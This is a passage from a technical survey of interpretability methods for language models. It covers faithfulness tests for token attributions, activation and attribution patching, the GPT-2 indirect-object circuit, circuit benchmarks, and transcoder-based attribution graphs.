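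How an analyst removes tokens can also reverse the verdict on an explanation. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive, and 50% confident when it gets no text. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives 72% confidence, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the preference and beat 92% of random sets. Replacing the other words with words from other texts, as in "gorgeous a seductive an", gives 61% confidence, so the same two words preserve only 39% of the preference and beat 68% of random sets.

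Basu and Chakraborty found the largest gap between deletion and replacement in a Llama 3.2 model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention-based explanations beat 86% of random sets under deletion and 43% under replacement. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, switching between the two tests moved the result across the 55% threshold they use for positive evidence. On long film reviews, replacement gave most models better results than deletion did, so it isn't simply a stricter test. They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

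Another solution is to train models on text with parts missing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a removal test is valid only if the model was trained on such text, because otherwise the result reflects how the model extrapolates. Their employer, Guide Labs, trained its model Steerling-8B to reconstruct text in which random tokens had been masked, so masking a token during a test gives the model a familiar kind of input. This doesn't help researchers explain an existing model, because retraining it would produce a different one.

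### Controlling how much text remains

Deletion tests can also be unfair when they remove more text for one scoring method than for another. Huang and Chan found this problem in a "soft" version of the tests in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). Their paper concerns decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, as GPT-2 and Llama do.

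The soft tests, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, use scores between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, the analyst keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, sets the rest to zero, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Every score therefore affects the result, whereas ordinary deletion tests depend only on which tokens are in the top group. But a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, which alone can bring the output closer to the original.

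On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients kept 18, and a removal method called Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores contain no information about the model, yet they got a better sufficiency (0.132) than integrated gradients (0.089) or Value Zeroing (0.032).

Huang and Chan correct for this by choosing a target share π of the text to keep. They raise all of a method's scores to the same power α, which they choose so that the average score equals the target:

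(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / *m* = π

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. If the target is 0.7, setting α to ½ changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7 and keep their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under the curve. For comprehensiveness, they use the adjusted scores as probabilities of removal instead.

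After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency across five datasets on both models that Huang and Chan tested. Random scores averaged 0.427 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.505 for the best method, and 0.365 on Mistral 7B, compared with 0.467. No method was clearly best. Comprehensiveness separated the methods less well. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average on both models, but on Llama random scores (0.779) did slightly better than attention weights (0.768).

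The scoring methods generally beat random scores only at targets above 50%. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Their correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the prompt still contains zeroed embeddings, and they acknowledge that it may therefore be unlike natural text.

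### Raising the metrics without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can get much better deletion scores without any change to its predictions or explanations on real text. They took classifiers based on BERT and added a second model that learned to recognise three kinds of input: a complete text, an explanation by itself, and a text with its explanation removed. The combined system then works as follows:

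- For a complete text, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For an explanation by itself, it reports 100% confidence in the original answer, which maximises sufficiency.
- For a text without its explanation, it reports 0% confidence in that answer, which maximises comprehensiveness.

The trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 on film reviews, and that of integrated gradients from 0.03 to 0.73 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on complete texts stayed the same in both cases. On the film reviews, the trick also raised the score for randomly chosen tokens from 0.01 to 0.65, whereas the best attribution method had reached only 0.38 without it.

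Nobody suggests that ordinary language models contain such a detector, but the experiment shows that a model's behaviour on complete text does not limit its behaviour on fragments. Deletion tests don't separate the two, so models that agree about every real review can get very different deletion scores for identical explanations. Comparing scoring methods on one ordinary model is safer, but the results still depend on how that model responds to fragments.

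Training a separate evaluator on randomly masked text doesn't remove the problem either. Hsia and colleagues tested EVAL-X, a metric that measures how well such an evaluator predicts the right label from the explanation alone. They looked up the original classifier's prediction and highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of that label. The evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy from these words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews to pass the test, even though the highlighted words show only which label the classifier chose and not how it chose it.

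### Subject–verb agreement

Tests with a known answer don't require deleting tokens. Arras and colleagues took the answer from English grammar. They collected about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number stand between the subject and its verb, as "Impressionists" does in "A report about the Impressionists has". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get these sentences wrong. A parser identified each verb's subject, which a good scoring method should score highly.

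Arras and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, using only the sentences that the model got right (between 92% and 97% of the total). They computed the token scores for the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. BERT fills in hidden words and can use the whole sentence, while GPT-2 and Llama received only the words before the verb.

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit, the two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient norm and input × gradient. They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

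| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Input × gradient | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
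| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP did best on Llama. Gradient norm tied for first place on the smaller BERT but was barely better than random on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the results differ so much between model families whose components are similar. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method validated on GPT-2 will work as well on Llama.

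The results also depend on how success is measured. When Arras and colleagues tested whether tokens in the subject had positive scores and all other tokens had zero or negative scores, ALTI-Logit and both versions of LRP did worse than random. They concluded that this measure was unsuitable, because there is no good reason to expect scores to differ in sign between the subject and the other tokens.

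A benchmark can mark the wrong token as correct. An earlier one by Ferrando and colleagues always marked the first subject in the sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. It scored methods by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct token always ranks first and ½ if it always ranks second. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with the original answers and 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected them.

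Even the corrected answers assume that the models rely on the subject. The models' high accuracy is good evidence that they don't rely on the nearest noun, but they could use other clues. In "A report about the Impressionists", the word "A" also signals a singular subject. If a model relied on that word, a faithful method would give it a high score, and the benchmark could mark that as an error.

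### Finding the decisive example

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) controlled the clues more tightly by inventing the tasks. They used few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples followed by a new question. The model has to work out the rule from the examples.

In one task, an example turns "a a" into "a a a a", and another turns "h h" into "h h h h". The rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. Every example in the prompt fits both rules except one, which turns "v v v" into "v v v v v". Doubling would give six letters, so the rule must be to add two, and the right answer for the question "i" is "i i i" rather than "i i".

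Ye and colleagues built five tasks of this kind:

| Task | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Copy the token at a fixed position | Copy the token that differs from the others |
| Add-or-multiply | Add a fixed number of tokens | Multiply the number of tokens |
| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing" | True if the first word is "The" |
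| Pos-title | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case |

A sixth task, associative recall, has no competing rules. The prompt pairs each key with a value, such as "g" with 3, and the model has to repeat the value for one of the keys.

The models were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) and Mistral 7B. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models to use the decisive example on nearly all the tasks, although the models showed similar trends without fine-tuning. Each task had 360 questions. In the five ambiguous tasks, each rule was correct for half of the questions. The decisive example could appear in any position except the first. Ye and colleagues discarded questions that a model got wrong.

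They tested erasure, gradient norm, input × gradient and integrated gradients. With the first three, they explained the model's preference for the right answer over the one the other rule would give. They scored each example by adding up its tokens' scores, except with erasure, where they removed the whole example at once. They then checked whether the decisive example had the highest score, and whether it was in the top two. The second check is more lenient because the decisive example rules out a rule only in combination with another example. With ten examples in the prompt, guessing would succeed 10% of the time on the first check and 20% on the second.

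Erasure did best overall, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours it, because removing the decisive example makes the correct rule impossible to determine. Gradient norm usually beat the two methods meant to improve on it, and integrated gradients was the weakest gradient method on all six tasks. Attention weights, one of the baselines, mostly did poorly. Gradient norm often beat another baseline, which chose the example whose text most resembled the question and its answer. No method worked reliably on the verb-object, tense-article and pos-title tasks.

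Ye and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients does poorly because of the path it follows from the all-zero baseline to the real prompt. For a single word such as "excellent", the points in between might resemble weaker words such as "good". But halfway to a prompt full of examples, the model may not be doing the same task, so the gradients there could be irrelevant. Replacing the all-zero baseline with padding tokens lowered accuracy further for Gemma 2 2B.

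The gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model to name the most helpful example worked better, especially on associative recall and linear-or-distinct. But when Ye and colleagues increased the number of examples for Gemma 2 2B from 10 to 50 and 100, the gradient methods held steady or improved, even though guessing became harder, and the model's own choices got worse. Success on a small model or a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a larger model or a longer prompt.

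The results for gradient norm are hard to reconcile with those of Arras and colleagues, who found that it performed close to random on Llama 3.2. The two studies used different Llama models, and the methods had to find a word in a sentence in one study and a whole example in a list in the other. Neither study establishes a general ranking of methods.

When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, all the methods did worse. Ye and colleagues gave the add-or-multiply task to a version of Gemma 2 27B trained to follow instructions, and scored the examples for their influence on the final answer. Gradient norm put the decisive example in the top two 37.6% of the time. Erasure did so 17.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Erasure gave 82% of the attribution to the model's reasoning, compared with 35% for gradient norm. As in the egg problem, direct scoring may miss influence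 that passes through the model's intermediate steps.

### Why erasure missed the decisive example

Only one example in each ambiguous task's prompt reveals which rule is correct, so erasure should have been nearly perfect on these tasks. To see why it wasn't, Ye and colleagues removed that example and checked how Gemma 2 2B answered. The model usually defaulted to one rule instead of guessing at random.

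On linear-or-distinct, the model was right 98% of the time when the correct rule was to copy a fixed position and 0.5% of the time when it was to copy the odd one out, so it almost always copied the fixed position by default. The table compares these defaults with how often erasure found the decisive example.

| Task | Correct without the decisive example when rule A applies | Erasure: in the top two | Erasure: highest score |
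|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Verb-object | 100.0% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Tense-article | 98.0% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Pos-title | 68.5% | 59.0% | 51.1% |

A strong default can produce scores like these. Suppose a model always follows rule A unless an example contradicts it. In the half of the questions where rule A is correct, removing the decisive example changes nothing, so every example scores about zero and their order is roughly random. A random order puts the decisive example first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time. In the other half, removing the decisive example reverses the answer, so it gets the highest score. Erasure should therefore rank it first in about 50% + 50% × 10% = 55% of questions, and in the top two in about 50% + 50% × 20% = 60%.

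The results for linear-or-distinct are very close to these figures, and those for verb-object and tense-article are slightly lower. On add-or-multiply, where the model had only a moderate preference, erasure nearly always succeeded. The model's preference on pos-title was about as moderate, but erasure ranked the decisive example first only 51% of the time, so a default rule can't fully explain the results.

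A low erasure score can therefore mean that the model was already biased towards the answer. As with the OR filter, a second source is enough to produce the same output, but here that source is a bias inside the model, so its effect can't be attributed to any token in the prompt.

An erasure score near zero is correct if the analyst wants to know what would happen without the example. But the fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B answered at least 98% of complete prompts correctly on every task, whichever rule applied, so changing the decisive example to fit the other rule would almost always change the model's answer. The model therefore responds to the example even when its default happens to be right. An analyst could detect this response by replacing the example with one that supports the other rule, instead of removing it.

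The same ambiguity arises when a model answers questions from documents. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage explaining that a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage may not change its answer, in which case the passage gets a low score. A system that keeps only high-scoring sources might then discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

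Trinh and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on material that also appeared in the prompt. They tested four methods that score passages, including one that approximates erasure and one based on Shapley values. On Llama 3 8B, the passage rankings from before and after fine-tuning overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

They regard this instability as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer does so whether or not the model has already learned the fact. That standard is reasonable for choosing which sources to show a user, but less convincing as a test of faithfulness. A model that has learned a fact may depend less on the passage, and a faithful score should then fall. Deletion tests can't distinguish this case from irrelevance, because removing a passage has little effect whether it is irrelevant or repeats something the model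 has already learned.

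## Scoring attention heads and layers

Token scores show which parts of a prompt an output depends on, but not where in the model the computation happens. To locate it, researchers score attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them. Activation patching measures each component's effect by experiment, and several faster methods estimate its results.

### Activation patching

The right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. To find the heads behind this answer, the analyst pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The quantity to explain is *D*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure,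 which has four steps for a single head:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record *D*.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. All later parts of the model recompute their outputs.
4. Subtract the new value of *D* from the old one.

patching effect = *D*(clean) − *D*(clean, with the head's output from the corrupted prompt)

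If *D* falls from 3 to 1, the head has an effect of 2. A negative effect means the head had been favouring "John".

The analyst can also insert a clean output into the corrupted run to see whether that part alone is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and the four-step version above noising. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a later head needs a signal from either of two earlier heads, as in the OR filter. Noising one of the earlier heads changes nothing, because the other still sends the signal, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the later head needs both signals, noising either earlier head disrupts the answer, but denoising just one does not restore it.

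Denoising can also credit a late component with work done by earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back the answer, because that output already contains the result of the head's work.

### The indirect object circuit

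In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small handles this task. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, with an average *D* of 3.56.

Ordinary patching combines a head's direct effect on the output with its effects through later heads. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only where it feeds into a chosen target and holds the other heads at their original outputs. Their corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names. They started at the logits and worked backwards through the model.

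Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large direct effect in favour of "Mary", and gave her name 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads Name Movers.

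They then looked for whatever made the Name Movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Path patching into the Name Movers' queries found four heads that attend mostly to the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the Name Movers paid more attention to the first "John". They called the four S-Inhibition Heads, with S standing for the subject. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

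| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction Heads | Produce the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
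| Name Mover Heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower her logit |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Copy the name if the Name Movers are switched off |

The signal about the repeated name could contain the name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues patched the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences in which only one of these differed. Changing the position produced at least 88% of the drop in *D* caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads, while changing the name had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mainly pass on where the first "John" is, which a list of high-scoring heads could not have shown.

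In the first of several tests of the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the model's *D*, but a simpler circuit without the Negative and Backup Name Movers did about as well, so this test can't establish which heads belong in the circuit.

Wang and colleagues next tested the circuit for completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave similar values of *D*. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two values differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original *D*. The circuit therefore leaves out something that matters when certain heads are removed.

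Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" would make it prefer the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the explanation, although they acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

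The explanation covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running normally in the main experiments. When they removed every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. They also could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". In a brief look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output didn't attend to the two names, so the same roles may not exist there.

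### Estimating patching effects with gradients

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every part and every prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, so patching each one on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Larger models have more connections, and each run takes more compute.

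Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much cheaper approximation, which he developed while working at Anthropic:

attribution patching = (a − a′) · ∇ₐ*D*

Here a and a′ are the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ₐ*D* is the gradient of *D* with respect to that output on the clean prompt. This is input × gradient applied inside the model, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Scoring every component takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the same approximation to connections between components in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. This version is known as edge attribution patching (EAP).

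Like input × gradient, attribution patching can give important parts scores near zero when *D* doesn't change linearly. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two types of failure that produce these false negatives.

On the indirect object task, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4 (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*). This head, one of the circuit's Previous Token Heads, has the seventh-largest effect under exact patching but ranks 27th under attribution patching.

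Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and that it is roughly:

size of error ≈ ½ |δᵀHδ|

Here δ is the change in the component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the quantity to be explained. An analyst can compute this term with one extra backward pass. Dividing it by the original estimate gives a warning score, which is high when the estimate is unreliable.

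They measured the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual questions | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

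The correction usually helps, but on Pythia a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual questions, even five steps left large errors. Attribution patching is therefore better for shortlisting components than for measuring their effects. The analyst can then patch the shortlisted components exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the errors on a few exactly measured components to correct the estimates for the others. This works because a component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task.

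### EAP-IG and relevance patching

Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, in a method called EAP-IG. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, the score is:

EAP-IG(*u* → *v*) = (zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*D*(x′ + (*k*/*m*)(x − x′))

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the two prompts, x and x′ are the prompts' embeddings, and ∇ᵥ is the gradient with respect to the input of *v*. The sum runs from *k* = 1 to *m*. EAP uses only the gradient on the clean prompt, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradients over *m* points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Hanna and colleagues use five points, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP.

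"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compares the circuits that EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching found for six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG found. On the indirect object task, however, the circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when using the logit difference, while those from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

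Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*, keeps the difference between the two outputs but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

RelP = (a − a′) · ρ

The coefficient comes from a backward pass that treats two things as fixed: the attention weights, as in CP-LRP, and the scale of each normalisation step. RelP takes about as much computation as attribution patching, but the analyst has to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

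Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, for example, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. One possible reason is that RelP treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend, which is how the S-Inhibition Heads work.

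Attribution methods that correlate highly with exact patching on one task can still rank components differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 across six tasks and five models.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Exact patching and its approximations score each part separately, and the analyst then builds a circuit from the highest-scoring parts. This can produce a poor circuit when parts interact. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, instead learns an order in which to add parts so that the circuit works well at every size. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like the nested Russian dolls that give the method its name.

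Every part *i* has a score sᵢ, which starts at zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, and a random budget *k* between 1 and one less than the number of parts.
2. Turn the scores into a mask, αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c). The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant c is chosen so that the mask values add up to *k*.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but mix each part's output with its output on the corrupted prompt, in the proportions αᵢ and 1 − αᵢ.
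4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model favours the right answer more strongly.

Suppose four parts have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. With a budget of 2, their mask values are about 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. With a budget of 1, they are about 0.58, 0.33, 0.06 and 0.02. All the values fall, but their order stays the same. Because the budget keeps changing during training, the same order has to work for both small and large circuits. Older mask methods need a separate training run for each circuit size, and Arora and colleagues estimate that covering the full range this way takes about 50 times as much compute.

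Training also replaces many parts of the model at once. Some steps weaken two duplicate heads together, so the scores can reflect their joint importance, which patching either head alone would miss. However, the scores describe a whole set of prompts, so they don't explain why the model gave a particular answer to one prompt.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores match a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can move the scores away from those values.

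### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same models and tasks. One of its two tracks concerns circuits. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

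Matryoshka Attribution took first place on the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. When it scored connections between components, its average result was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. These numbers are values of the circuit performance ratio (CPR):

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) d*k*

Here Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share *k* of the model's connections. Its faithfulness, f, is the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that the circuit reproduces. The benchmark measures f at ten values of *k*, from 0.1% to 100%, and estimates the area under the curve of f against *k*.

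A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, not that they matched it better. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that favour the other answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. Arora and colleagues also trained their scores to maximise the logit difference that f is based on, so part of the method's success comes from optimising the quantity that the benchmark measures.

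Another problem they point out is that large circuits dominate CPR. Half of the area comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the connections, and less than 1% comes from circuits with at most 1% of the connections. Even ordering the connections randomly gives a score of about 0.25, because f rises from about 0 to 1 as the second half of the connections is added.

Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and counts how often a circuit scores the right answer higher, regardless of the margin. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution was better than integrated gradients or close behind, depending on which parts of the model it scored. When they made small budgets more common during training, it beat integrated gradients, but its CPR score got somewhat worse.

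The benchmark has a second measure, the circuit–model distance (CMD), which is closer to the question of how a model solves a task:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| d*k*

CMD is 0 when the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's at every circuit size, and a stronger preference also counts as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding parts of the model that improve performance and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm.

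*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method can score worse on CMD for correctly identifying a part with a strong negative effect, because adding that part to a small circuit lowers f and increases the distance.

In the original CMD results, exact patching of connections did very well on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small (0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits) but badly in Qwen (0.49). EAP-IG, which only approximates patching, scored 0.02 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered because they could only run it on fewer examples. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later tested RelP on Llama 3.1 and reports that it had the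 best CMD on three of five tasks and the second-best on the other two.

### What a high component score establishes

A high score from exact patching shows that a part of the model affects the output being studied, relative to the corrupted prompt used. Gradient methods only estimate this effect. The choice of corrupted prompt matters because a part that produces the same output on both prompts scores zero, even if the model depends heavily on it. For example, a head that only detects that a name should come next would score zero if both prompts call for a name.

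Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an indirect object prompt. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, they give:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | The indirect object's name and position |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
| Mary and John …, Sally gave | Whether a name is repeated |
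| Alice and Bob …, Charlie gave | All parts relevant to the task |

In the second row, the indirect object is the first name in both the clean and the corrupted prompt. A head that carries only the indirect object's position could therefore score highly with the first corruption and near zero with the second, without any change in what the head does.

An effect measured for one part may also change when another part changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test for two heads, A and B, where A feeds B. Let A′ and B′ be their replacement outputs. The analyst compares B's effect with and without the change to A:

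*D*(A, B) − *D*(A, B′)  and  *D*(A′, B) − *D*(A′, B′)

Patching one head at a time gives the first difference but generally not the second, because B recomputes its output when A changes. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing experiments on an S-Inhibition Head and a Name Mover in GPT-2 small. When they held the Name Mover's output fixed, its effect hardly depended on the S-Inhibition Head. The median change was 2.62% of the effect's usual size, and the change was also small on 24 new prompts. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. For this pair, an analyst can reasonably reuse the score measured for the Name Mover alone, but would have to test other pairs separately.

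## Attribution graphs of learned features

A score for an attention head or an MLP block combines everything that component does, and large components do many unrelated jobs. Single neurons have the same problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the model's computation into features and connects them in an attribution graph, which shows which features contributed to other features and to the output on one prompt. The nodes are parts of the model's internal computation, unlike those in other researchers' graphs of the steps in a model's written reasoning.

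### Transcoders

MLP blocks were the main obstacle to tracing features through a model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. The effect of one feature on another through an MLP block therefore depends on what else is active at the time. Their solution is to replace the block with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to predict the block's output from its input:

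z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the block's input, z lists the feature activations, and ŷ is the predicted output. The function f sets weak activations to zero. Each feature has one set of weights in W_enc that determines what it responds to, and another in W_dec that determines what it adds to the output. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constants. Training reduces the gap between ŷ and the block's true output, and penalises activating many features at once. Nearly all features are therefore zero on any given token.

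To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so the predicted output at layer *l* is:

ŷˡ = Σₖ W(*k* → *l*) aᵏ, for *k* from 1 to *l*

Here aᵏ lists the feature activations in layer *k*. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it misses a substantial part of what the MLP blocks do.

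### Building a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for one prompt and one output token as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features.
2. Add error nodes, which contain the difference between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation step at their values from this run.
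4. Calculate the weight of every connection between nodes.
5. Prune the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
7. Change groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the third step, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The weight of the connection from feature *s* to feature *t* is:

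edge(*s* → *t*) = aₛ · w(*s* → *t*)

Here aₛ is the activation of *s*, and w is the sum over all direct paths from the output of *s* to the input of *t*, either along the residual stream or through attention heads with frozen weights. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 1, and an error node that contributes −1. The three edges are 2, 3 and −1, so the total input to "say Austin" is 4. The feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

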